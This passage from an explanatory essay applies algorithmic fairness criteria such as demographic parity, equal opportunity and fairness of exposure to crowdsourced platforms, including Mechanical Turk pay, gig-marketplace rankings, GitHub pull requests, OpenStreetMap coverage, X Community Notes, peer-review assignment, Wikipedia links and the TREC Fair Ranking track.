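The deletion rule also requires editors to judge people they can't see. Only the author knows whether someone reviewed a draft, so administrators have to rely on signs such as references to books that do not exist. Some people's own writing may look machine-made, perhaps because they learned English from textbooks. Under equal opportunity, drafts that a person wrote or properly reviewed would have the same chance of surviving whatever the author's first language. To test this, a researcher could collect drafts whose origins are known, hide the authors' names and ask administrators which ones they would delete.

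## What do the criteria mean for crowdsourced work, maps and fact-checks?

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, but some social machines pay people or affect what they can earn. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, companies pay people small sums for tasks such as transcribing handwriting or labelling photographs. Comparing groups is easier there than on Wikipedia because every worker submits something and the site records what each one earned.

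### Equal pay and equal labour

Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, turn three fairness criteria into rules about pay:

| Rule | What must be the same in each group | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Pay | Demographic parity |
| Equal pay for equal labour | Pay, among people who did the same labour | Equal opportunity |
| Equal labour for equal pay | Labour, among people who got the same pay | Predictive parity in its strict form ("sufficiency") |

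Equal pay for equal labour protects a worker who earns less than someone doing the same work, while equal labour for equal pay protects a worker who does more work than someone earning the same. Peng and colleagues match equal pay for equal labour with equal opportunity, but this criterion is closer to equalized odds because it covers workers at every level of labour, not only those who did the most.

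The two rules about labour conflict when one group works more than the other, even though they sound almost identical. For example, a site might pay each person $10 or $5 after an imperfect check of their output. In both groups, 80% of the people who worked for two hours get $10, as do 20% of those who worked for one.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who worked two hours | 50 | 20 |
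| People who worked one hour | 50 | 80 |
| Paid $10 after two hours | 40 | 16 |
| Paid $10 after one hour | 10 | 16 |
| Average hours of those paid $10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average hours of those paid $5 | 1.2 | 1.06 |

Equal pay for equal labour holds, but at both levels of pay, members of group a worked longer on average. This is again because base rates differ, with half of group a working for two hours but only a fifth of group b. The site could make it harder for one-hour workers in group b to earn $10, but group b would then earn less for the same labour.

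Peng and colleagues derive the general result from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on risk scores. A more accurate measure of labour reduces the conflict, and a perfect one would remove it.

But labour is hard to measure. Peng and colleagues note that better technology or luck can let one person produce more than another with the same effort. If group b has older computers, its members may need 90 minutes for a transcription that takes others an hour. A fixed price per transcription is equal pay for equal labour if labour is measured in transcriptions, but not if it is measured in hours.

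Peng and colleagues propose letting workers vote on how to divide a bonus. In their experiment, 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk would first spend up to an hour transcribing handwriting. The vote would be hypothetical for half of them, because people often choose differently from their stated preference when money depends on it. The paper reports no results. Fast workers could also outvote a slow minority, which is a weakness of using a vote to test fairness.

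### Reviews and search positions

On the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr, customers choose from a list of workers or of the services those workers offer. Anikó Hannák, Christo Wilson and other researchers collected profiles from both sites in December 2015 and hired people to judge each worker's race and gender from the photograph. Mic reported in *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* that apparent white women on TaskRabbit had 10% fewer reviews than apparent white men, and apparent Asian men had 13% fewer.

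In search results, white men appeared at position 6.5 out of 15 on average and Black men at 7.4, but Black and Asian women ranked higher than white women. Comparing all women with all men would have blurred these differences.

These comparisons are of positions, so they bear on demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires comparing workers who are equally good at the job, but the main evidence of quality is a worker's reviews and completed jobs, which depend on earlier customers. Suppose two equally good cleaners join on the same day, and one appears third in the list and the other tenth. After a month, the first has done 12 jobs and the second four. A researcher who compared only workers with the same number of completed jobs would treat the second cleaner as less experienced and might find nothing wrong with the lower position.

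In BloombergQuint's *Studies Show Racial and Gender Discrimination Throughout the Gig Economy*, Wilson said that the companies had not designed discriminatory systems but had enabled people to act on their biases. The structure of the marketplace seems to matter, because the researchers found bias in reviews on both TaskRabbit and Fiverr but no similar effect on Fiverr's search results. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* cites a similar case on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, where design choices turn differences in how men and women behave into a gap in outcomes. Still, the ranking method is not the only difference between the two marketplaces, since TaskRabbit sends workers to customers' homes and Fiverr's jobs are done online.

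### Errors in the data that workers produce

Crowd workers can also be unfair to the people their work is about. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) discusses an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The workers' false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants by about as much as those of COMPAS, a program American courts use. Hiding the defendants' race made little difference.

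Goel and Faltings propose choosing the workers carefully. Each worker first completes test questions with known answers, including positive and negative cases from both groups. The organiser uses the results to estimate each worker's error rates for each group, then calculates how often to give each worker a task. The calculation maximises expected accuracy subject to three limits: the groups' error rates may differ only slightly, no worker may receive too large a share of the tasks, and the average cost must stay within the budget.

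Dividing tasks between biased workers can produce fair data. Suppose one worker wrongly labels 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants who do not reoffend as future offenders, while another makes this mistake for 20% and 30%. If the first worker gets a third of the tasks and the second gets the rest, the false positive rate is 26.7% for both groups.

Goel and Faltings tested the method on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. They had to simulate all of the workers' answers, using error rates estimated from 400 real workers. With more test questions, the gap between the groups came closer to the permitted limit, and accuracy was about as good as with a method that ignored fairness.

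The method depends entirely on the test questions, so it can't be used for tasks without a right answer. Goel and Faltings note that even for reoffending, the truth is available only for people whom judges released. The method could also reduce some workers' income. If workers from one region share a bias, they will get fewer tasks, so a rule that protects defendants will make workers' pay less equal.

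### Women's and men's code

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, anyone can propose a change to a public project by making a "pull request", which the project's owners then merge or reject. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) studied about three million pull requests from 2010 to 2015. GitHub does not ask for users' gender, so the researchers looked for it by matching email addresses with public profiles on Google+, a social network.

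Terrell and colleagues expected owners to accept women's code less often, but owners merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. The researchers ruled out several explanations. Women's changes were larger on average and slightly less likely to address a problem the project had already listed. Women also had the advantage from their first pull request, so it did not arise only because discouraged women had left.

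Much of the gap between women's and men's acceptance rates seems to come from who made the requests. Among outsiders, meaning people without special rights in a project, the gap was much smaller, with owners accepting 62.1% of women's requests and 60.7% of men's. The confidence intervals for these figures imply that outsiders made about a third of women's requests but 45% of men's. If everyone else was an insider, owners accepted about 87% of requests from women insiders and 86% from men insiders. If women and men had the same mix of insiders and outsiders, the overall gap would have been about one percentage point instead of four.

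These figures all measure demographic parity among submissions. Testing equal opportunity would require knowing which changes deserved acceptance, which GitHub does not record. Terrell and colleagues partly addressed this by separating outsiders whose gender was identifiable from those whose gender was not. Men had the higher acceptance rate when gender was identifiable. Since women did slightly better among outsiders as a whole, the quality of their code is unlikely to explain that gap. They conclude that bias against women exists even though women on GitHub may be more competent overall.

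The comparison resembles an experiment that hides names from reviewers, except that programmers choose what their profiles reveal. If women who use a photograph and a full name tend to be newer to programming, inexperience could explain some of the effect.

Acceptance rates also leave out most of the inequality. A project could treat every submission fairly and still consist almost entirely of men's code. In Terrell and colleagues' data, women made fewer than 5% of the pull requests. *A large-scale analysis of bioinformatics code on GitHub* found that women were 12% of the developers in its main set of projects but contributed only 6% of the saved changes, so the average woman contributed a little under half as many as the average man. In high-profile projects, women were 7% of the developers and contributed 2% of the changes.

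### Coverage on a volunteer map

OpenStreetMap has places where Wikipedia has biographies. The groups might be rich and poor districts, or towns and villages, and the favourable outcome is that a building or a road appears on the map. "Equal coverage" can then mean at least three things, as two invented districts show:

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 10 km² | 5 km² |
| Residents | 20,000 | 60,000 |
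| Real buildings | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Buildings on the map | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Mapped buildings per km² | 400 | 800 |
| Mapped buildings per 1,000 residents | 200 | 67 |
| Share of real buildings on the map | 80% | 40% |

Riverside has twice as many mapped buildings per square kilometre as Hillside, a third as many per resident, and half as many per real building. Coverage per square kilometre is the least useful measure for fairness, because equalising it would require a desert to have as many mapped buildings as a city of the same size. Equal coverage per resident is a form of demographic parity, but this measure understates coverage in places where many people share a building. Mapping the same share of real buildings in each place corresponds to equal opportunity, except that a building qualifies by existing rather than by merit.

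Equalized odds would also require that buildings that no longer exist, or never did, have the same chance of appearing on the map in both districts. Predictive parity would require that a building shown on the map be equally likely to exist in either district, which matters to an ambulance driver relying on the map.

Existence is a firmer reference truth than notability because a building is either there or not, but somebody still has to count the buildings. An official register may omit homes built without permission, and a program that finds buildings in satellite images may mistake a row of small houses for one large one. If Riverside's count were 5,000 instead of 10,000, its map would seem 80% complete, the same as Hillside's. The places with the worst maps may also have the worst records, in which case the gap between districts will look smaller than it is.

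The result also depends on what counts as mapped. Remote volunteers can trace roofs from satellite images, but they usually cannot tell which building is a clinic or what residents call the street. A tracing campaign could raise Riverside's building coverage to 100% without adding any addresses. Equal coverage may also be the wrong target if the map is for emergencies. If Riverside floods every spring, there is a good case for mapping it first, and more thoroughly than Hillside.

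### Fact-checks written by users

On the social network X, users can propose a short note that corrects a misleading post, and other users rate whether it is helpful. The system, called Community Notes, displays a note only if people who usually disagree both consider it helpful. It estimates this with a formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

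The system estimates all these values from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its support and the note's helpfulness stays low. Under the basic rule, the system displays notes with helpfulness above 0.4 and viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

A displayed note is an unfavourable outcome for the person who wrote the post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

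| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two, so the people who propose notes and the people who rate them contribute about equally to the gap. Renault and colleagues also sampled 474,394 posts and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, so the difference per post is even larger than 2.3 to one, and demographic parity clearly fails.

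If Republicans' posts received notes more often, that would be unfair if raters were biased against them, but not if Republicans posted more misleading claims. Equal opportunity distinguishes these cases because it requires only that accurate posts from each party have the same chance of avoiding a note. Renault and colleagues treat a note being rated helpful as a sign that the post was misleading. This is reasonable for counting misleading posts, but it cannot test whether the raters are biased, because their ratings determine both which posts get notes and which posts count as misleading.

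Published Community Notes are also an incomplete record of which posts are misleading. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note and nobody was polarised, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it left more than 40% unpublished under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. The simulated camps were the same size, so these errors would not by themselves produce a partisan gap, but they mean a post without a note may well be misleading.

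Renault and colleagues offer one argument against rater bias. The imbalance toward notes on Republicans' posts grows from 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among helpful ones. If the imbalance arose because the system had too many Democrats proposing notes, the need for agreement from both sides should reduce it.

This is good evidence against a simple advantage in numbers, but it does not rule out a difference in party loyalty. Suppose there are 100 sound notes on each party's posts, and everybody accepts sound notes about the other side. If Republicans also accept 60% of the sound notes about their own side and Democrats accept only 40%, the system will display 60 notes on Republicans' posts and 40 on Democrats', a ratio of 1.5 with no difference in conduct. Loyalty does affect which notes people write. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a study of 213 million ratings, found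 that 71% of notes fell on the same side of the main political divide as their authors.

A study in *Nature* by Mosleh, Rand and others offers better evidence because it judged conduct without Community Notes. Flam explains in a column for Bloomberg Opinion that the study used ratings of news sites by fact-checkers, by a politically mixed group of laypeople and by Republicans alone. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the study covered 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 election. Supporters of Donald Trump were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as supporters of Joe Biden, but they also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy sites. They did so even when only Republicans had rated the sites, so bias against Republicans can hardly explain that difference in sharing.

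Politicians show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of Republicans' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022. The share for Democrats was below 1% in both periods. But these studies rate whole sites, and Renault and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of posts contain links.

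An experiment could measure the raters' bias directly. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes five studies in which Americans decided whether to flag abusive or merely critical comments that attacked either their own side or the other. As the title indicates, participants often favoured their own side instead of flagging equally severe abuse at the same rate whoever its target was. Researchers could test Community Notes in a similar way by attaching the same false claim and the same note to a Republican's account and a Democrat's, then comparing the ratings.

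On present evidence, unequal conduct probably explains much of the gap, but the figure of 2.3 does not measure the ratio of Republicans' misleading posts to Democrats'. *Request a Note* (2025) finds partisan differences between the posts for which users request a note and those that receive one, but does not establish whether these differences come from biased selection or from who spreads misleading content.

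Divisions other than party may matter too. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also disagree along a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along this second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were worse. But the result makes it less likely that people who trust health agencies are imposing their notes on people who don't, which matters because Renault and colleagues found the largest partisan gap in posts about health.

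### Notes in small languages

Greek speakers could have a different complaint about Community Notes, that hardly anyone checks what they read. Andreou and Sirivianos compared how often X publishes notes in different languages, first as the figures stand and then as they would be if each language's notes had the same distribution of ratings as notes in general:

| Notes | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
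|---|---|---|
| All languages | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

The adjustment removes the Greek shortfall, so the publication rule does not seem to treat Greek notes worse than others that receive as much attention. The typical Greek note gets 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes.

This is a form of conditional statistical parity, and the condition is debatable. The lack of ratings is what leaves Greek readers without notes, so adjusting for it removes the disadvantage from the comparison. The adjustment is appropriate for checking the rule, but the share of misleading Greek posts that carry a note would better measure whether Greek readers get the same protection as others. That measure is similar to the share of real buildings that appear on a map. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes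 in the data are in Greek, which suggests that the share of misleading Greek posts with a note is small.

AI programs might help to fill the gap. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 24 automated accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18% of these, more than double the rate for notes by people, so AI programs wrote at least roughly one in seven of the displayed notes. But people still have to rate the notes. If programs wrote thousands of notes in Greek, the same few raters would have to cover them all, and each note might get even fewer ratings than now.

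### A criterion without predefined groups

Academic peer review usually has no agreed right answer about which work deserves to succeed, so the best available comparison is often between groups' acceptance rates. *Gender differences in peer reviewed grant applications, awards, and amounts* combined studies covering about 1.3 million grant applications. On average, reviewers funded 22.7% of women's applications and 24.3% of men's, and the pooled difference of about one percentage point was not statistically significant. But women made only 30% of the applications, and when people applied again for a grant, women's success rate was nine percentage points lower than men's.

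In *Group Fairness in Peer Review*, Aziz, Micha and Shah (2024) propose a criterion for assigning reviewers to papers at large computer science conferences, where researchers in small fields complain that their papers go to people who know little about the subject. The criterion needs neither a right answer nor a list of groups. It uses a concept from game theory called the "core". An assignment is in the core if no set of researchers could leave, hold their own conference, and all get better reviewers for their papers. In the breakaway conference, each paper must still receive the same number of reviews, and nobody may review their own paper or exceed the normal workload.

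For example, a conference might have two linguists and two vision researchers, each of whom has written one paper and reviews one paper. On a scale of ten, a linguist's review is worth 9 to a vision researcher and 6 to the other linguist. A vision researcher's review is worth 5 to the other vision researcher and 3 to a linguist.

| Assignment | Each linguist gets | Each vision researcher gets | Total |
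|---|---|---|---|
| Each field reviews the other | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Each field reviews itself | 6 | 5 | 22 |

A program that maximises the total will have each field review the other's papers. The linguists would then do better by leaving and reviewing each other's papers, so this assignment is not in the core. The assignment in which each field reviews its own papers is in the core, because the linguists already have their best reviewers and the vision researchers can't do better without the linguists.

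Demographic parity and equalized odds protect only the groups an analyst has thought to compare. The core covers every possible set of researchers, including, as Aziz and colleagues point out, a new interdisciplinary field that nobody has named yet. But using it requires knowing which reviewers each author would prefer. Conferences estimate these preferences from researchers' areas of expertise and stated wishes.

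Aziz and colleagues proved that an assignment in the core always exists under certain conditions, and found an efficient way to compute one. In their method, each author points to the best available reviewer for a paper. Whenever these choices form a closed loop, such as A choosing B, B choosing C and C choosing A, everyone in the loop gets their choice. This can leave someone without a reviewer, as when two of three authors review each other, so a second stage rearranges a few assignments without giving any group a reason to leave.

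They compared their method with two that major conferences have used, on data from three conferences. In samples of 100 papers, both existing methods gave some group a reason to leave in at least 90% of runs. The gain from leaving was often modest. At one conference, every member of the breakaway group could have improved their reviewers' total score by about 5% under one method and 9% under the other, which is too little to justify organising a new conference.

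Staying in the core reduced the total match between papers and reviewers by 10% to 22% compared with the method that maximises it, and the worst-served paper usually did worse than under either existing method. The new method also assumes that every paper has one author, every author reviews, and nobody submits many papers, which Aziz and colleagues admit is unrealistic for computer science conferences.

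A more basic limitation is that the core gives a group only what it could achieve alone. When each paper needs three reviewers besides its author, a group of three researchers cannot hold its own conference, so the core does not protect them as a group however poor their reviews are. Greek speakers on X would likewise have no more raters on a site of their own, so by this criterion the near-absence of Greek notes would not be unfair.

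## Can attention be shared fairly without a recommender?

Wikipedia has no recommender (a program that picks articles to suit each reader), but some articles still get much more attention than others. Search engines send the largest share of readers. *Orphan Articles* (Arora, West and Gerlach, 2023) cites a figure of 38% for the share of page views that come from links between articles, while Ladyzhensky's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* gives an estimate of 20%. Other readers start from the front page, where volunteers choose what to display. On a social network that lists posts newest first, attention depends on who follows whom and when people look.

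*Visibility layers* (Beytía and Wagner, 2022) divides the making of Wikipedia's gender gap into three stages: selecting subjects, writing about them, and positioning the articles relative to each other. An encyclopedia could select women and men at equal rates and still position the articles about women where few readers would see them.

### Two meanings of equal exposure

Exposure is the attention an item can expect because of its position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a standard estimate for ranked lists:

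exposure at position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

Singh and Joachims give the example of a website that shows employers six software engineers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Ranking by relevance puts all the men above all the women. Exposure falls from 1 for first place to 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.36 for sixth, so the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which seems to refer to the difference between the two averages. As a ratio, the women get 45% less. The men's small lead in relevance could also come from prejudice among 3% of the employers.

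There are two common ways to define fairness here, and *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) gives a measure for each. The first requires equal average exposure for each group:

exposure of group a = exposure of group b

The second requires exposure in proportion to average relevance:

exposure of a ÷ relevance of a = exposure of b ÷ relevance of b

The first is demographic parity with attention as the favourable outcome. The second resembles equal opportunity. It requires that relevant items get the same average exposure in both groups, if every item is either relevant or not and irrelevant items get no attention.

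The women's average relevance is 96% of the men's, so under the second definition they should get 96% of the men's exposure. No single order of the six people achieves this, but the website can show different orders to different employers and reach that ratio on average over time.

### A feed with the newest posts first

Nobody chooses the order of posts in a chronological feed. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) describes the version on Twitter (now X), which users could select instead of the company's curated feed. It listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first.

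Suppose a network has 800 members from a majority and 200 from a minority. Everyone follows 40 accounts, posts five times a day, and reads the 20 newest posts once a day at a random time. Each person's feed receives 200 posts a day, so a follower has a one in ten chance of seeing any given post:

expected views per post = number of followers × 0.1

Each majority member follows 37 majority accounts and 3 minority accounts, while each minority member follows 22 majority accounts and 18 minority accounts. If no one preferred their own group, everyone would follow 32 majority accounts and 8 minority accounts.

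| | Majority authors | Minority authors |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from majority members | 29,600 | 2,400 |
| Follows from minority members | 4,400 | 3,600 |
| Followers per author | 42.5 | 30 |
| Expected views per post | 4.25 | 3 |
| Share of all posts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all views | 85% | 15% |

The feed fails demographic parity because a minority author's post gets 29% fewer views than a majority author's. Whether it meets the second definition depends on what relevance means. If a post is relevant only to its author's followers, every author reaches a tenth of the people who want to read the post, and the feed is fair. But majority members might enjoy minority authors' posts just as much if they saw them, in which case follower numbers understate the posts' relevance and the feed is unfair. Follower numbers are a poor standard for judging present attention because they are partly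 a result of past attention.

Minority authors could compensate by posting more. If they posted ten times a day, twice as often as majority authors, each would get about 24 views a day, compared with 19 for a majority author. But each of their posts would get only 2.4 views, compared with 3.8.

### Preference for one's own group

The shortfall in this example comes from the majority's preference for its own members. The minority's preference for its own members reduces the shortfall. If minority members followed accounts in proportion to group size, minority authors would have 20 followers each instead of 30.

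Networks with mutual connections can behave differently. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, studied a model in which people join a network one at a time. "Homophily" is the tendency to connect with similar people. Each newcomer chooses contacts with a probability proportional to

preference for the contact's group × number of connections the contact already has

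The preference is h for the newcomer's own group and 1 − h for the other group, so h = 0.5 means no preference. Popular people attract more newcomers, so early advantages grow.

For a minority of 20%, the results were:

| Preference for own group (h) | Minority's share of connections |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone connects only with the other group) | 50% |
| 0.5 (no preference) | 20% |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Below 20% |
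| 1 (everyone connects only with their own group) | 20% |

At h = 0, every connection has one end in each group, so each group gets half. The minority does worst at around h = 0.8, because majority newcomers mostly ignore it while popular majority members still attract some minority newcomers. At h = 1, the groups are completely separate, so minority members compete only with each other. The minority's shortfall is worse among the best-connected people, which matters if a search engine or an employer looks only at the top of a list.

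An earlier version of the paper, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), compares the model with real networks. In a network of scientific collaborators, where homophily was moderate, women's share of the best-connected scientists was below or close to their share of all scientists. In a network of citations between two branches of physics, where homophily was much stronger, the smaller branch was heavily under-represented among the best-connected papers.

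Whether a minority should stick together therefore depends on the network. *Stronger together?* (2024) calls it a "homophily trap" when closer ties within a minority reduce its members' opportunities. But *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* reports that in one-way networks, a minority can get its fair share of high ranks if both groups prefer their own members and the minority's preference is stronger. The feed above is closer to a one-way network, since an author doesn't have to follow anyone back.

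### Links to women's biographies

On Wikipedia, links take the place of followers. Wagner and colleagues (2016) ranked 893,380 English biographies by PageRank, using the links between them. Women were the subjects of 16.8% of the biographies of people born since 1900, but of a smaller share of the top-ranked ones at every cutoff. Among people born earlier, women were under-represented only in roughly the top thousand.

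Wagner and colleagues compared these results with artificial networks, including some with shuffled links, and concluded that editors favour men when they create links. The comparison shows that the general shape of the network does not explain the pattern, but not that editors left out links they should have made. For example, ministers' biographies link to the biography of the prime minister they served under, and most prime ministers have been men.

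Married couples could partly supply the reference truth that links lack. Wagner and colleagues (2015) found that articles about women tended to link to men more than the reverse, and advised editors to check that if a woman's article links to her husband's, his links back. A researcher could take all married couples in which both people have articles and compare how often wives' articles link to their husbands' with how often husbands' articles link to their wives'. Because marriage is the same relationship from either side, a systematic difference would be hard to justify.

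Arora and colleagues studied "orphans", articles that no other article links to. In November 2022 there were 8.8 million of them across 319 language editions, or 14.7% of all articles. On English Wikipedia, the rate was about 5%. Women were the subjects of 29% of its orphan biographies but 19% of all its biographies, so a woman's biography was about 1.7 times as likely as a man's to be an orphan. On Catalan Wikipedia, the shares were 42% and 20%, which made a woman's biography 2.9 times as likely to be an orphan.

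Arora and colleagues tested whether links bring readers by comparing 36,707 orphan articles that gained at least one link in one language with the same articles in another language, where they remained orphans. Over the next three months, views rose by 6.5% more where the article had gained a link. Four fifths of these articles had gained exactly one link. Articles that lost all their links lost 13% of their views relative to the same articles in other languages. In both cases, the change came from readers following links within Wikipedia, which makes it likely that the links caused it. The study doesn't show whether the extra views were new or were drawn from other articles. If readers simply moved from one woman's biography to another's, the average attention to women would stay the same.

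Campaigns to write about women have not solved this problem. Ladyzhensky describes a study by Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón of more than 11,000 biographies, about 3,000 of which volunteers had created or edited at events run by two feminist groups. These biographies of women averaged more views than those of men or other women, but readers following links were still much less likely to reach a woman artist than a man. The campaigns therefore succeeded if exposure is measured by page views, but fell short if it is measured by position in the network.

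### Wikipedia's front page

Wikipedia's front page had more than 148 million readers in January 2023. *Wikipedia's front page ten years evolution* (Ferran-Ferrer, Centelles and Fernández, 2025) covers the 22,075 biographies that appeared on the English version between March 2013 and February 2023. Of these, 29% were of women and 70.8% were of men, which the paper treats as a serious imbalance.

Women's 29% share of front-page biographies is low compared with their share of the world's population, but not compared with their share of the biographies available to choose from. If about 20% of all biographies are of women, a woman's biography was about 1.6 times as likely as a man's to appear on the front page. One possible reason is that the "Did you know" section features new and newly improved articles. Women's share of new biographies is higher than their share of old ones, so volunteers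 who picked new biographies at random could get close to 29% without favouring anybody.

Ferran-Ferrer and colleagues also argue that the gap has widened, because men outnumbered women by 630 in 2017 and by 1,191 in 2022. But that difference can grow just because the front page has more biographies. If the front page went from 30 women and 70 men to 70 women and 130 men, the difference would rise from 40 to 60 even though women's share rose from 30% to 35%.

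Counting appearances also treats all positions on the page alike. The day's featured article has a long summary at the top, while a person in the list of anniversaries may get a single line. If women appeared mostly in the lists, their share of attention would be lower than 29%.

In the Spanish edition, women were the subjects of 18% of the 849 biographies. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers only articles that had gone through the selection process for "good" or "featured" status. Spanish Wikipedia does have an explicit rule about exposure. If several anniversaries are equally suitable under all the other guidelines, editors should prefer women, little-known countries and unusual professions. Because the rule applies only to ties, it could raise women's exposure without displacing anything editors consider more suitable.

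### Choosing a target for TREC

The same questions arise when a program ranks articles for editors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's annual Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) sets tasks for research teams who build search systems. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), TREC's Fair Ranking track began in 2019 with academic abstracts and moved to Wikipedia in 2021. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) explains the Wikipedia task and its results.

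Each query described the subject of a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who look after articles on one topic. In the first of two tasks, a system had to return 1,000 articles for the volunteers to work on. The favourable outcome was attention from editors, who might improve the article, rather than from readers. Articles were grouped by continent and, for biographies, by gender.

The measure, called attention-weighted rank fairness, works in three steps. It first gives each position a weight:

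weight at position i = 1 / log₂(max(i, 2))

The top two positions get 1, the third 0.63, the fourth 0.5 and the thousandth 0.1. It then adds up the weights of each group's articles and divides by the total, which gives the group's share of attention. Finally, it compares these shares with a target:

fairness = 1 − distance between the actual shares and the target shares

The organisers had to decide how much exposure each group should get. Matching the groups' existing shares of relevant articles would have rewarded systems that reproduced Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would have ignored real differences in relevance. Nobody knows what the shares would be in a world without bias, so Ekstrand and colleagues averaged the existing shares with each continent's share of the world population, or with equal shares for gender.

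Suppose a topic has four relevant biographies, and one is of a woman. The gender target for women is halfway between 25% and 50%, or 37.5%. Women get 20% of the attention if her biography is ranked third and 32% if it is first, so even the best order misses the target. A system could add irrelevant biographies of women, but the organisers discouraged this by multiplying the fairness score by a relevance score.

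Averaging the two definitions of fair exposure was a reasonable way to run a competition, but the resulting target matches neither. A system that meets this target gives women more attention than their share of relevant articles, but less than half of all attention. Ekstrand and colleagues call the target a compromise, and weighting the two definitions differently could change which system wins.

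The results suggest that a system can be much fairer by this measure while losing little relevance. The system with the most relevant results scored 0.217 for relevance and 0.66 for fairness, and the overall winner scored 0.207 and 0.83. However, 0.66 is a less impressive fairness score than it looks, because two systems that returned almost nothing relevant still scored about 0.62.

A second task required systems to produce 100 shorter lists for each query, on the assumption that different editors would see different lists. Like the website with six engineers, these systems could then spread exposure over many lists instead of fitting it all into one.

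### Steering editors with SuggestBot

TREC's organisers did not test whether editors would work on the articles that the systems ranked highly. Houtti, Johnson and Terveen ran such a test in *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (2023), using SuggestBot, a program that sends lists of 30 articles to Wikipedia editors who request them. SuggestBot normally chooses articles similar to those an editor has already worked on.

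The first analysis covered 82,650 suggestions that SuggestBot made in 2021. The odds that an editor would work on a suggested article within 30 days were almost 50% higher for women's biographies than for men's. But SuggestBot had already selected all of these articles as good matches for the editor, so the result did not show what would happen if it suggested more women's biographies by accepting worse matches.

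For almost four months in late 2022, Houtti and colleagues randomly changed some of SuggestBot's suggestions. In some places on the list, SuggestBot chose the best match that was a biography of a woman or a non-binary person, an article about the global south, or an article on an important topic such as medicine or climate change. In others, it chose an equally poor match without that feature, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the subject from that of the weaker match.

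| | 2021 | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of suggested biographies | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| Women's share of suggested biographies that editors worked on | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| Global south's share of suggested regional articles that editors worked on | 22.3% | 29.3% |
| Important topics' share of suggested articles that editors worked on | 7.5% | 11.4% |

Editors worked on 1.5% of the suggestions in the gender group, the same as the overall rate, and Houtti and colleagues found no significant loss of interest in any of the three groups. They infer that editing histories partly reflect what editors happen to come across. A man who looks up the players during a football World Cup final may edit only men's biographies that evening, although he would have edited women's just as happily. A program that learns from his history will then keep suggesting men's biographies.

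The evidence for equal interest is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In the gender group, editors worked on only 57 of 3,781 articles, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.1% to 1.9%. In 2021, women made up a larger share of the biographies editors worked on than of those SuggestBot suggested. That difference disappeared when SuggestBot suggested more biographies of women that were weaker matches, so suggesting even more might bring smaller returns. Editors worked on none of the 56 suggested biographies of transgender and non-binary people, though at a rate of 1.5% the expected number was less than one.

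### Measuring concentration without group labels

All of these measures require knowing who belongs to which group. Social networks often lack this information, and collecting it can be illegal or invade users' privacy. Ghosh and colleagues examined whether general measures of inequality could stand in for it. One is the share of attention that goes to the top 1% of authors. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

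Gini = sum of the differences between every two people ÷ (number of people × total attention)

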